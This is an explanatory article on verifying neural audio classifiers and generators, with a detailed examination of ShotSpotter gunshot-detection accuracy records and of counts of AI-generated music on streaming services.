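# Music genre classifiers, environmental sound classifiers and audio generators as targets for neural network verification

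## How neural audio models work and what a verifier proves about them

A neural audio model is a program that gets its behaviour from weights fitted to example recordings rather than from rules written by a programmer. Classifiers take in a recording and return a label, such as a musical genre or the name of a sound source. Generators produce new music, speech or sound effects, usually from a text prompt. Neural network verification means trying to prove that such a model has a given property for every input in a given set. Most of this work concerns image classifiers and controllers, and work on audio came later. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes its verifier as the first able to certify realistic speech classifiers built on recurrent networks.

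*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) lists music genre classification, environmental sound classification (naming the source of a sound that is neither speech nor music, such as a siren or a dog) and audio generation in one sentence of its introduction, to motivate the verification of audio models. Its own experiments use synthetic noise and spoken Japanese vowels. The introduction treats generation as a form of classification, although the two works it cites for generation, WaveNet (a 2016 model of raw audio) and a 2018 model of musical structure, both describe generators. The grouping is convenient, but genre and sound classifiers share nearly all their machinery, while a generator must be verified against a different kind of property.

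### From a waveform to a label

A digital recording is stored as a waveform, a list of numbers with one for each sampling instant. Ten seconds at 16,000 samples a second make 160,000 numbers. Some networks work on the waveform directly, but most audio classifiers begin with a front end, a fixed series of steps that turns it into a smaller set of features. Ryou and colleagues describe these steps for a classifier of spoken digits, and music and sound classifiers commonly use the same ones. With Ryou and colleagues' settings, half a second of a siren at 8,000 samples a second goes through the front end as follows.

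1. Framing cuts the 4,000 numbers into overlapping frames of 256 samples (32 milliseconds), with a new frame every 200 samples. The clip yields 19 full frames.
2. Pre-emphasis subtracts from each sample about 0.97 times the sample before it, which strengthens the weak high frequencies. A bell-shaped window then fades the edges of each frame.
3. A Fourier transform rewrites each frame as a mixture of pure tones, here 129 of them from 0 to 4,000 Hz. Squaring the strength of each tone gives its energy.
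4. Ten triangular mel filters each add up the energy of neighbouring tones. The filters are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as human hearing is.
5. A logarithm compresses the result, so that equal ratios of energy become equal steps.

The front end outputs a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of 19 time steps by 10 frequency bands, or 190 numbers in place of 4,000. It computes this with a matrix multiplication, a squaring, another matrix multiplication and a logarithm. A verifier can handle the matrix multiplications easily, but squaring and the logarithm are curved functions, which a verifier of this type has to enclose between straight lines.

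Many proofs start from the features and omit the front end, which simplifies the mathematics but makes the result harder to interpret. Spectrogram values are on a log scale, so the same faint hiss can change a nearly silent cell a lot and a loud cell hardly at all. A limit on the change per cell therefore does not correspond to any one loudness of noise in the room.

The classifier itself is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and passes the results through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

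A convolutional network treats the spectrogram as an image. It slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over the image, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. The network then pools the responses.

A recurrent network processes the spectrogram one time step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. In the LSTM (long short-term memory), the most common recurrent design, gates with values between 0 and 1 control the memory. The new memory is the forget gate times the old memory, plus the input gate times a candidate value. The output is the output gate times a squashed copy of the new memory. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that the loop in such a network runs exactly as many times as the input has steps. A verifier can therefore unroll the loop, which turns the LSTM for the siren clip into 19 linked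 copies of one cell. Any imprecision in how the verifier approximates one copy carries over to the next.

A transformer cuts the spectrogram into patches and computes a weight for each pair, which determines how much one patch affects the processing of the other. These weights involve products and exponentials of quantities that all vary at once, which makes transformers hard to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe two transformers from the field's annual contest. Their proposers shrank them to two and three layers to keep verification feasible. The networks label small photographs with about 60% accuracy.

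All three designs output one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A final softmax function usually turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax never changes their order, so Pal and Johnson drop it and reason about the scores directly.

Unlike a classifier, a generator takes a short input, typically a prompt and some random numbers, and produces a long output. Three minutes of stereo sound at 44,100 samples a second amount to nearly 16 million numbers. Generators produce this output by sampling. WaveNet computes a probability for each possible value of the next waveform sample, draws one, and repeats, while other generators start from pure noise and remove it in stages. The same prompt therefore gives a different piece on each run, and there is no single correct output. Fixing the random numbers turns a generator into a deterministic function that a verifier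 can in principle handle, but someone still has to specify a computable property of the output. The contest reported by Ladner and colleagues includes an example with images, in which a generator draws a picture for a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the request, so a proof shows that the picture matches the request only to the extent that the second network's estimates are accurate.

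### Specifications and local robustness

Nobody can define mathematically what makes a recording jazz or a sound a siren. Albarghouthi makes the same point about cats in photographs and concludes that full correctness is an unrealistic goal for such tasks. People can still specify partial requirements. In one of his examples, adding inaudible noise to a lecture recording should not make a network assign the lecture to another subject.

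A specification is a requirement in exact form. It consists of a set of inputs, the precondition, and a condition on the outputs, the postcondition. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the general shape, for a network f:

x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out

A property holds if every input in one specified set gives an output in a second specified set. A counterexample is an input in the first set whose output lies outside the second. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, verifiers usually look for a counterexample and prove the property by showing that none exists.

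The property that researchers study most is local robustness. Take a recording x₀ and a number ε, and let the perturbation set be all inputs that differ from x₀ by at most ε in every coordinate. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⟹ class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀)), for every x.

The double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change in any single number. Other ways of measuring the change give other perturbation sets. The predicted class must score higher than every other class for every input in the set.

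The formula does not refer to the true label, so a network that labels every clip "siren" is perfectly robust. For this reason, Ryou and colleagues test only recordings that the network already classifies correctly. The formula is also local, so a proof for one clip does not apply to any other. Its usefulness depends on ε. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a negligible ε produces a proof that does not reflect the network's real robustness, while a very large one admits inputs so different from the original that a change of class is reasonable.

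### Perturbation sizes in decibels

Audio researchers state ε in decibels. Ryou and colleagues divide the largest sample of the perturbation by the largest sample of the recording, take the base-10 logarithm of the ratio and multiply by 20. Every 20 decibels is therefore a factor of ten in amplitude. At -20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's peak, at -40 dB it is a hundredth, and at -90 dB it is 10^(-4.5), or 0.0000316, of the recording's peak.

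Ordinary 16-bit audio has 32,768 levels on each side of zero, so one step is 0.0000305 of full scale. If a recording peaks at full scale, a perturbation at -90 dB moves each sample by about one step, the smallest change the format can hold, and one at -70 dB moves it by about ten steps. Ryou and colleagues test their spoken-digit classifier on perturbations between -90 and -70 dB. For a quiet recording that peaks at a tenth of full scale, a -90 dB perturbation is a tenth of a step, well below the rounding error from saving the file.

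Much other work on audio reports a signal-to-noise ratio, where, by contrast, a higher number means a quieter perturbation. That ratio usually compares average power rather than peaks, so converting between the two measures requires the waveforms.

### A proof by hand

A very small network is enough to show how a verifier works, and how it fails. Suppose a classifier has two input features, x₁ for the energy in a low band and x₂ for the energy in a high band, and has to tell a siren from a drill. It computes

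h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

siren score = h₁ and drill score = h₂ + 1.

One clip has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Then h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, the siren score is 3, the drill score is 2, and the prediction is "siren". The verifier checks whether the prediction stays "siren" when each feature may change by up to ε.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest sound verification method, replaces every number with a range. For ε = 0.2, x₁ lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and x₂ between 0.8 and 1.2. Their sum lies between 2.6 and 3.4, and their difference lies between 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 and 2.2 − 0.8 = 1.4. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The siren score is at least 2.6 and the drill score at most 2.4, so these few additions prove that none of the infinitely many points in the square can give "drill". Pal and Johnson apply the same rule to their audio networks, counting a clip as robust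 when the lower bound of the desired class is no smaller than the upper bound of every other class.

For ε = 0.3 the same steps give a siren score of at least 2.4 and a drill score of at most 2.6. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails even though the property is true. Both hidden values are still positive throughout the square, so the siren score minus the drill score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₂ − 1, which is at least 0.4 because x₂ is at least 0.7. The bounds were loose because the lowest siren score occurs at x₁ = 1.7 and the highest drill score at x₁ = 2.3, and no clip has both values.

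For ε = 0.6 the property is false. The point x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0.4 lies in the square and gives the siren a score of 2.4 and the drill 2.6. Interval arithmetic fails here too, so its failure alone does not distinguish this case from the previous one.

A verifier can tighten loose bounds by dividing the input set. For ε = 0.3, it can split the range of x₁ at 2. The siren then scores at least 2.4 and the drill at most 2.3 in the lower half, and at least 2.7 and at most 2.6 in the upper half, so the siren scores higher across the whole square. A verifier can also use linear relaxation, which encloses each curved function between two straight lines and tracks how every quantity depends on the inputs, so that x₁ cancels as it did in the margin above. The result depends on which linear bounds are chosen, as Ryou and colleagues show on a single LSTM cell with an input between -1.2 and 1.2. The goal is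 to prove that the difference between two outputs stays above zero. Their initial bounding planes guarantee only that it stays above -0.11. Tuning the planes to this property with an optimiser raises the guarantee to 0.01, which completes the proof without changing the network. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 contest, combines linear bounds with repeated division.

Each ReLU whose input may be positive or negative splits the verification problem into two cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases. Meng and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge in practice, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

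### Tests, attacks, proofs and certificates

A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if the verifier returns "true" whenever the property holds. Interval arithmetic is sound but, as the case of ε = 0.3 showed, incomplete. Meng and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between soundness, completeness and finishing in reasonable time, and observe that recent tools mostly give up completeness.

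Much of the evidence about audio models comes from elsewhere: from test sets, attacks and statistical certificates.

Accuracy on a test set estimates how often the model will be right on recordings that resemble the test recordings. The model may label a clip correctly but mislabel a slightly altered copy, and the accuracy figure does not cover that copy because each test checks only one input.

An attack searches the perturbation set for an adversarial example, usually by following the gradient, the direction in which the score of the right class falls fastest. If the search succeeds, anyone can confirm the result by running the network on the altered input. Ladner and colleagues report that when two tools disagree, the contest rules require the tool that claims a violation to produce a counterexample, which the organisers then run through the network themselves. If the search fails, that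 does not prove that no adversarial example exists. SoundnessBench, one set of contest problems, contains planted counterexamples that standard gradient attacks have difficulty finding, in order to catch verifiers that wrongly return "true". Szász and colleagues observe that a procedure that declares a network robust whenever its attack finds nothing is complete by definition, since a true property has no counterexample to find, but it is not sound.

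A proof from a sound verifier covers every input in the perturbation set, including those that no attack would try, but only for one network, one clip and one ε. If the verifier fails to find a proof, the property may be false, the bounds may be too loose, or the verifier may have run out of time.

Ladner and colleagues report results for an image classifier that show how much these measures can differ, even for a network trained to make proofs easier. The network correctly labels 83.54% of 10,000 small photographs. α,β-CROWN proves for 66.04% of the photographs that no change of up to 2 brightness steps in 255 alters the correct answer. For another 6.58%, it reaches no verdict within 1,000 seconds. That leaves about 11% that the network labels correctly but mislabels after some change within that limit.

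Statistical certificates rely on sampling, usually through randomized smoothing. A program classifies many noisy copies of a recording and uses the votes to calculate a radius within which the majority class cannot change. Because the votes are a sample, the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. It covers the voting procedure, not the network alone, so an operator who runs the network once per clip does not have the guarantee. The method works without knowledge of the network's internals and on networks far too large for a deterministic proof.

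Even a sound proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. The proof normally treats the network as a function of exact real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step, and the result depends on the precision and the order of the operations. For example, Szász and colleagues note that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double. They used such differences to build networks that behave correctly in exact arithmetic but change their answers in a particular computing environment. These networks misled every verifier they tested. The attacker must tamper with the network and know where it will run. In a model that nobody has tampered with, rounding matters mainly when the proved margin between two scores is very small.

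## Music and sound classifiers in use, and their record in the field

Pal and Johnson list surveillance, industrial monitoring and media library management among the uses that justify verifying audio models. How much a proof could add in each depends on how much harm the errors do and which part of the system causes them. Police gunshot detection has a detailed public record on both points, because cities pay for it and their auditors can demand the logs. Errors in music tagging do slight harm to many people, few of whom find out.

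### Tagging, search and recommendation in music

Music companies use classifiers to describe recordings when there are too many to listen to. According to Cyanite, which sells such a service, catalogues grow by thousands of tracks a day. Its networks take a spectrogram of each track and return tags for genre, mood, energy and instruments. Customers can then search the tags, type a description of the music they want, or ask for tracks that sound like one they already have. Recommendation systems can use the same information alongside listening histories. The analysis of a track's sound matters most in the first weeks after release, because a new track has no listening history.

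Cyanite is a vendor, and its account gives no error rate for a catalogue in use. Cyanite does acknowledge that tempo and instruments are often easier for a model to identify than genre and mood, which are more subjective.

Even a good genre classifier makes many errors on a large catalogue. One that labels 90% of a million tracks correctly mislabels 100,000, and people dispute some of the labels in any case. For a listener, a wrong tag usually means hearing a song that does not fit and skipping it. The artist may lose more, because people who search for folk do not find a folk song tagged "country", and the artist cannot see those searches. Rights holders who license music to films and advertisements have the same problem with mood tags, since an editor looking for something tense chooses from the first page of results and does not learn which tracks were missing. A recommender can compound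 the mistake by playing the track to people who dislike the genre, whose skips then count against it. A false label of "AI-generated" can do even more harm, because a platform may stop recommending the track altogether.

Hardly anyone reports such errors, so a count of complaints would reveal little about how often tags are wrong.

A verifier could check, for example, that a track keeps its tag when somebody turns the volume down slightly or saves the file in a compressed format. If the tag changed, two copies of one recording would appear in different search results. But a company with a million tracks would need a million such proofs to prevent errors that each do little harm.

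### From a bang to a police alert

The best-documented gunshot detector is ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking. Ramjee and Wong, in *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech*, cite the company's figure of more than 180 American cities using it. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) describes how the system works. Microphones around a district pick up a noise, and an algorithm flags it if it resembles gunfire. The system calculates the location from the times and angles at which the sound reached several sensors. An employee at a SoundThinking review centre then listens to the audio. If the employee decides it was a gunshot, the company publishes an alert and a dispatcher sends officers.

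The reviewers therefore decide the final label. In New York they dismiss most of what the sensors pick up, according to the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. SoundThinking aims to alert police within 60 seconds, and the auditors measured an average of 43 seconds between sound and alert in June 2023. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, told the Associated Press that people make more mistakes under such time pressure.

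When a shooting is missed, a wounded person can be left waiting until somebody calls 911. A false alert sends officers to a street where they expect an armed person and find residents. The Chicago inspectors found evidence that frequent alerts in an area had changed how some officers perceived and treated people there.

### What police found when they arrived

Denver7's *Denver leaders are deciding the future of gunshot detection technology* has the most recent count, which runs to June 2026. Ramjee and Wong used Detroit police records, the New York and Chicago auditors used their own cities' logs, and each looked for a different result.

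| City and period | Alerts | Result counted | Number | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver, 2020 to June 2026 | over 25,000 | arrests | 655 | under 2.7% | Denver7 |
| New York, June 2023 | 940 | confirmed shootings | 122 | 13% | New York City Comptroller |
| Detroit, February 2018 to November 2022 | 5,853 | alerts that led to a recovered firearm | 798 | 13.6% | Ramjee and Wong |
| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 | evidence of a gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1% | Chicago Office of Inspector General |

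The shares cannot be used to rank the cities, because a patrol may find shell casings without finding anyone to arrest, and because the shares depend on record-keeping. Chicago recorded an outcome for only 41,830 of its alerts, and police found evidence in 10.9% of those. In Detroit the researchers, whose study was still under peer review, traced arrests to just two of the 5,853 alerts. At one meeting the city's police chief credited ShotSpotter with 256 arrests in 2025, and at another with 78. The Conversation, the news site that interviewed the two researchers, asked the department which number was right and had no answer by its deadline. Denver police respond to an alert only if the system reports at least three shots, someone has also called 911, or the area is a known hotspot.

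### Unconfirmed alerts and false alerts

Low shares like these do not prove critics' claim that most alerts are false. In the New York audit's figures for June 2023, police confirmed 122 of 940 alerts as shootings and judged 47 unfounded, meaning that something else, such as firecrackers, had made the noise. They could not settle the other 771. The share of correct alerts could therefore be anywhere from 13%, if none of the 771 were gunfire, to 95%, if all were. It could even be below 13%, because police count a 911 call about a shooting as confirmation, and callers can also mistake fireworks for gunfire.

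SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* gives plausible reasons to think the true figure is high: officers may arrive late or have little time to search, gunmen pick up their casings, and witnesses leave or refuse to talk. The company also calls the alert itself digital evidence of gunfire, but an alert cannot be evidence of its own accuracy, which is the point in dispute. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* quotes the police department's more modest argument that a lack of evidence does not prove that no crime took place.

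Another of the company's arguments relies on a study that can't show its alerts are accurate, because the study used ShotSpotter data to count shootings. SoundThinking's *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller's Report* cites the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, for the claim that people report fewer than a fifth of gunshots to 911. According to the Chicago inspectors, the underlying result is that residents reported about 12.4% of shootings in Washington, DC. Any firework that ShotSpotter had published as gunfire would be counted in the study as a shooting that nobody reported.

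Critics' figures, by contrast, overstate how often gunshot detectors are wrong. *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them* (Tuccille, 2026) quotes a report by Jonathan Hofer of the Independent Institute, a think tank, that puts false-positive rates above 80% in major cities. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (New York City Comptroller, 2025), Brad Lander, then the city's comptroller, said that "false positives" send officers to backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time. His own office's audit does not support that claim, because the 87% includes unconfirmed alerts as well as unfounded ones, and police had established a harmless cause for only 5%.

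*SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, lists traffic and construction equipment among the known causes of false alerts. The city logs cannot show how many alerts are false. Researchers could estimate the number by having experts label a random sample of the audio without seeing the system's classifications, or by firing guns and setting off fireworks at known times and places.

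### The 97% figure and the contract formula

SoundThinking says that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate. Its evidence is an audit it commissioned, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023). Edgeworth calculated an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022 and found that 0.36% of that year's 270,367 alerts were false.

Both numbers depend on customers to report mistakes. An alert counts as correct unless a police department complains about it and SoundThinking's own review upholds the complaint. Officers who find an empty street have little basis for a complaint, since they do not know what made the noise. Edgeworth tested whether departments that rarely report errors were inflating the result, and found that leaving out the tenth of customers that reported least changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point. This test would miss under-reporting that nearly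 all customers share. New York's police classed 5% of alerts as unfounded in June 2023, about fourteen times Edgeworth's rate across all customers. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) conclude that the company's method of deriving its accuracy figures lacks reasonable scientific rigour.

New York's contract has a similar weakness. It requires the system to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire, leaving out silenced and small-calibre weapons, and measures this as

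published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives).

A missed incident is a confirmed shooting that the system did not detect. A false negative is a confirmed shooting that the system detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed as another sound. The formula counts false alerts as published alerts, not as errors, so they raise the score.

ShotSpotter's contract score counts every published alert as a correct detection, whether or not it was gunfire. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter published 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and had 5 false negatives, so it scored 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. If all 105 alerts were gunfire, it found 78% of the known shootings. If only 20 were, it found 20 out of 50, or 40%, but its score would still be 78%. Publishing another 105 alerts for slamming doors would have raised the score to 210 ÷ 240, or 87.5%. According to a later summary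 by the Comptroller's office, its 2024 audit found that the contract gives the company a significant incentive to over-report. Under this formula, ShotSpotter fell short of 90% in Manhattan in 8 months of 2022 but met its target in the other boroughs, and it exceeded 90% in all five boroughs in the first half of 2023.

### Missed shootings

A shooting that ShotSpotter misses is recorded only if somebody reports it another way. Type Investigations (2024) compared Chicago police records of shootings with ShotSpotter's alerts from January 2023 to August 2024. The reporters excluded shootings indoors and in vehicles, which the system is not designed to detect, and counted any alert within half a mile and one hour as a match. They found an alert for about 78% of shootings and reckless discharges, and for 70% of those in which a bullet hit someone. The contract required 90%. The monthly rate ranged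 from nearly 86% in February 2023 to about 70% in July 2023.

The wide matching window favours the company. Chicago had more than 70,000 alerts across roughly 100 square miles in those 20 months. If they had been spread evenly, the chance of an unrelated alert within half a mile of a given spot in a given hour would be about 4%. Shootings and alerts cluster in the same neighbourhoods and on the same nights, so chance matches must be more common than that.

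A spreadsheet the reporters obtained from the police showed no alert for 41% of fatal and non-fatal shootings in the covered area. That is higher than the reporters' own figure of 30%, but the police listed every shooting, apparently including those indoors. SoundThinking replied that the analysis used selective and misleading data, and that Chicago's police had never found it in breach of the contract. The second point is true, but the police emailed the company at least 575 times in 2023 about shootings it had missed or put in the wrong place.

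Even a correct alert may only duplicate a 911 call. In Chicago, officers gave aid to 498 gunshot victims after ShotSpotter alerts between December 2020 and May 2024, and in 30 of those cases nobody had called 911. In New York, 33 of the 122 shootings confirmed in June 2023 had no matching call.

Researchers disagree about whether the alerts speed up police responses. The New York auditors found that officers reached alerts 1 minute 38 seconds sooner than they reached 911 reports of outdoor gunfire. Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn't reduce crime* describes a similar result for Kansas City and Chicago, with no gain in public safety. The Detroit study found no measurable change in response times, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026). UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports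 that responses to the most urgent emergencies became 4.2 minutes faster where Chicago had switched off the sensors. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* reasonably objects that a before-and-after comparison does not establish a cause. These results matter to a city deciding whether to renew its contract, but they do not measure classification accuracy.

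### Why an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if the event it detects is rare enough. Suppose a city has 2,000 sensors, about as many as New York, and each raises a false alarm once every 1,000 hours, or roughly every six weeks. Suppose also that 200 outdoor shootings happen in a month and the system catches 95% of them. These figures are invented, except for the number of sensors.

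- In 30 days the sensors listen for 2,000 × 720 = 1,440,000 hours.
- They raise 1,440,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,440 false alarms.
- They catch 0.95 × 200 = 190 shootings.
- The share of alarms that are real is 190 ÷ (190 + 1,440), or about 12%.

If a detector catches a fraction d of S shootings and raises f false alarms per sensor-hour over H sensor-hours, the share of its alerts triggered by real shootings is dS ÷ (dS + fH).

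The classifier in this example is excellent by the usual standard of accuracy. If each sensor picks up ten loud bangs an hour, the network classifies 14.4 million bangs in the month and mislabels 1,440 of them as gunshots, so it is right about 99.99% of the time. But bangs from other sources outnumber gunshots by 72,000 to one, so most of the alarms are false. For half of them to be real, each sensor could raise only about one false alarm every ten months.

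Human review can greatly increase the share of alerts that are real. If reviewers reject nine out of ten false alarms and pass 95% of real alerts, 144 false alarms and about 180 real alerts remain, so 56% of published alerts are real. But the system then finds 90% of shootings instead of 95%. A stricter threshold in the software would also remove false alarms but miss more shootings.

Unlike the example, a real system compares several sensors to locate a bang. This filters out a door slamming beside one microphone but is less effective against fireworks that a whole neighbourhood can hear. The example's 12% is close to New York's 13%, but it depends on invented numbers, so the match is not evidence that New York's unconfirmed alerts were false.

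The same arithmetic applies to searches for rare music. Suppose a catalogue of a million tracks holds 1,000 from a small genre, and a classifier finds 90% of them but also gives the genre's tag to 1% of the other tracks. A search for the genre then returns 900 correct tracks and 9,990 wrong ones, so about one result in twelve is correct.

A police department needs to know the false-alarm rate, which local robustness does not address directly. A proof about one recorded firework does not limit how often the network will mistake other fireworks for gunshots.

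### Sirens, homes, machines and wildlife

A driverless car with a siren classifier can detect an ambulance before its cameras do, for instance around a corner. If it misses the siren, it may block the ambulance or drive into its path. If it detects a siren that is not there, it slows or pulls over, and the driver behind may have to brake hard. Both errors carry some risk of a collision, so the car's makers cannot make the system safe just by setting it to react to anything that resembles a siren. The car's behaviour is also a poor measure of the classifier's accuracy, because the cameras can pick up the flashing lights when the classifier has failed, and the route-planning software can choose the wrong lane when the classifier was right. To measure the classifier, an operator would have to record its output separately and compare it with the sounds that were present.

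Phones and smart speakers can listen for smoke alarms and breaking glass. A missed sound matters most to deaf users, who may have no other warning, and to families who are away from home. Smoke alarms are easier to detect because they repeat a fixed pattern of beeps. Breaking glass sounds different each time, and a dropped tumbler can sound much like a smashed window. Break-ins are also rare. If a detector raises one false alarm a year and a burglar breaks a window in that home once in 200 years, the owner will receive about 200 false alarms for every real one. Many owners will stop checking after the first few false alarms.

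Factories use similar models to detect failing machines by their sound. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, point to growing interest in this use, as shown by MIMII, a collection of recordings of industrial machines, and by the anomalous sound detection contest run by DCASE, a research community for sound recognition. Developers seldom have many recordings of a machine breaking down, so they commonly train a model only on the sounds of healthy machines, and the model raises an alarm when a new sound differs too much from them. Installing another machine nearby can trigger a false alarm. A false alarm leads to an inspection or a stopped production line, and a missed fault can destroy the machine.

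Results on MIMII and in the DCASE contest measure performance on a fixed set of recordings, not how many breakdowns a factory has avoided. Park and colleagues warn that a model with good results on curated data may become unstable when microphone gain changes or a sensor drifts. But factories have one advantage over police departments in collecting evidence from the field, because a technician can open the pump after an alarm and see whether anything is wrong.

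A change of gain would also be well suited to verification. It multiplies the waveform by one number, so the perturbation set is a line instead of a space with thousands of dimensions. In a log-mel spectrogram, it adds the same constant to every cell, apart from rounding and any floor that the front end sets for near-silence. An engineer could ask for a proof that a healthy pump never sets off the alarm when the gain is up to 3 decibels too high or too low. This requirement would correspond to a fault that really occurs.

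Ecologists use classifiers to find animal calls in long recordings. A miss lowers the count of a species, and a false alarm can lead them to record a rare bird where it does not live. There is usually time for an expert to listen to a sample of the detections and estimate the error rate before anyone relies on the result. Detection is more urgent when the aim is to catch people in the act. SoundThinking (2026) reports that in 2025 it expanded a project that uses its acoustic technology to prevent fish bombing, which is fishing with explosives.

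### Errors outside the network

Many of the failures in these records did not involve a neural network. In the summer of 2026, the city of Roanoke, Virginia, ended a trial of a rival gunshot detector, made by Flock Safety, after workers had put 30 of the first 41 sensors in the wrong places. Tuccille quotes a local newspaper's explanation that someone had mistyped addresses, more than once entering "Grange Ave." instead of "Orange Ave." In Chicago, ShotSpotter missed a 55-round shooting in 2022 because nearby sensors were not working properly, a SoundThinking executive admitted in an email described by Type Investigations.

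Manhattan's figures for 2022 come closest to separating the causes of missed shootings. The New York City Comptroller lists 156 shootings that the system did not detect and 57 that it detected but dismissed as something else. Almost three quarters of the known misses therefore occurred before the software or a reviewer had classified the sound. ShotSpotter attributed the undetected gunfire to street noise, building density and the type of construction in Harlem, and it moved and replaced sensors there. Buildings can muffle a shot or add echoes, which changes a recording far more than the perturbations of -90 to -70 dB for which Ryou and colleagues tested their speech classifier. A proof about the network could apply only to those of the 57 dismissed shootings that the software rejected. The audit does not give that number, because it counts the software's and the reviewers' rejections together.

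False alerts are no easier to trace. Researchers found that ShotSpotter was associated with unfounded reports of gunfire in Chicago. They suggest in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* that the system sometimes mistakes other loud noises for gunfire, but they did not have the data to establish the reason. The network may have scored a firework too high, the company may have set the threshold too low, or a reviewer may have misheard. To find out which, an investigator would need, for each alert, the recording, the network's score, the threshold, the reviewer's decision and independent evidence of what made the noise. The 2023 law review article argues that SoundThinking has largely ignored the validation tests that would supply such evidence.

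The recording of a missed shooting may be gone. According to Michigan Public, ShotSpotter says it deletes raw audio within 30 hours unless it leads to a confirmed gunshot. The rule protects people whose voices the microphones might pick up. But if police learn of a missed shooting two days later, nobody can run the sound through the network again to see how it was scored, and a verifier would have no recording to build a proof around.

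## Audio generators in use, and their record in the field

The use of audio generators is better documented than that of gunshot detectors. Streaming services count the generated tracks they receive, and a court in Munich has compared some generated songs with the hits they resemble. The record is much fuller for music than for speech or sound effects, though, and most of the figures come from companies with money at stake.

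### Music, speech and sound effects on request

Suno, an American company, runs one of the most widely used music generators. A user types a description, optionally with lyrics, and gets a finished song with vocals. According to The Statesman, users were making around 7 million tracks a day in September 2025. Suno says that more than 100 million people have used it and that over 2 million pay for it, figures repeated in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*. Its v6 models, launched on 9 September 2026, also accept audio, images and video as prompts and can change a single lyric or chorus, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (2026) takes the new editing tools as a sign that Suno is now trying to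 attract people who already make music. Suno also mentions caregivers who make songs for people with dementia.

Udio is its closest rival. Stability AI's Stable Audio makes both music and sound effects. Google added its Lyria 3.5 model to the Gemini app in September 2026 (McNeal, 2026, *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic*), so anyone with that app has a music generator.

Speech generators read text aloud, either in a stock voice or in a copy of a person's voice made from a sample recording. Publishers use them for audiobooks and dubbing, and companies use them to answer the telephone. People who are losing their speech can use them to keep a version of their own voice. Editors use sound-effect generators to make footsteps, rain or slamming doors for a game or film scene, instead of recording the sounds or looking for them in a library.

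### Deezer's counts of generated tracks

The French streaming service Deezer runs a detector for AI-generated music on the tracks it receives and publishes the results. In April 2026 it reported 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of deliveries. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a statement from Deezer's press office, reports nearly 90,000 a day, with such tracks making up more than half of deliveries on peak days.

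Some headlines left out that AI tracks made up over half of Deezer's uploads on peak days, not on average. Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* gives the claim both with and without the peak-day qualification. April's figures work out to about 170,000 deliveries a day, of which about 95,000 were not fully generated. If those 95,000 stayed constant, 90,000 generated tracks a day would be just under half of average daily deliveries.

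Deezer's totals are harder to reconcile with the daily deliveries it reported. It says it tagged over 13.4 million generated tracks in 2025, and over 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. That leaves about 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or 118,000 a day, well above the reported figures. The detector may also have flagged tracks already in the catalogue, or the two totals may count different things.

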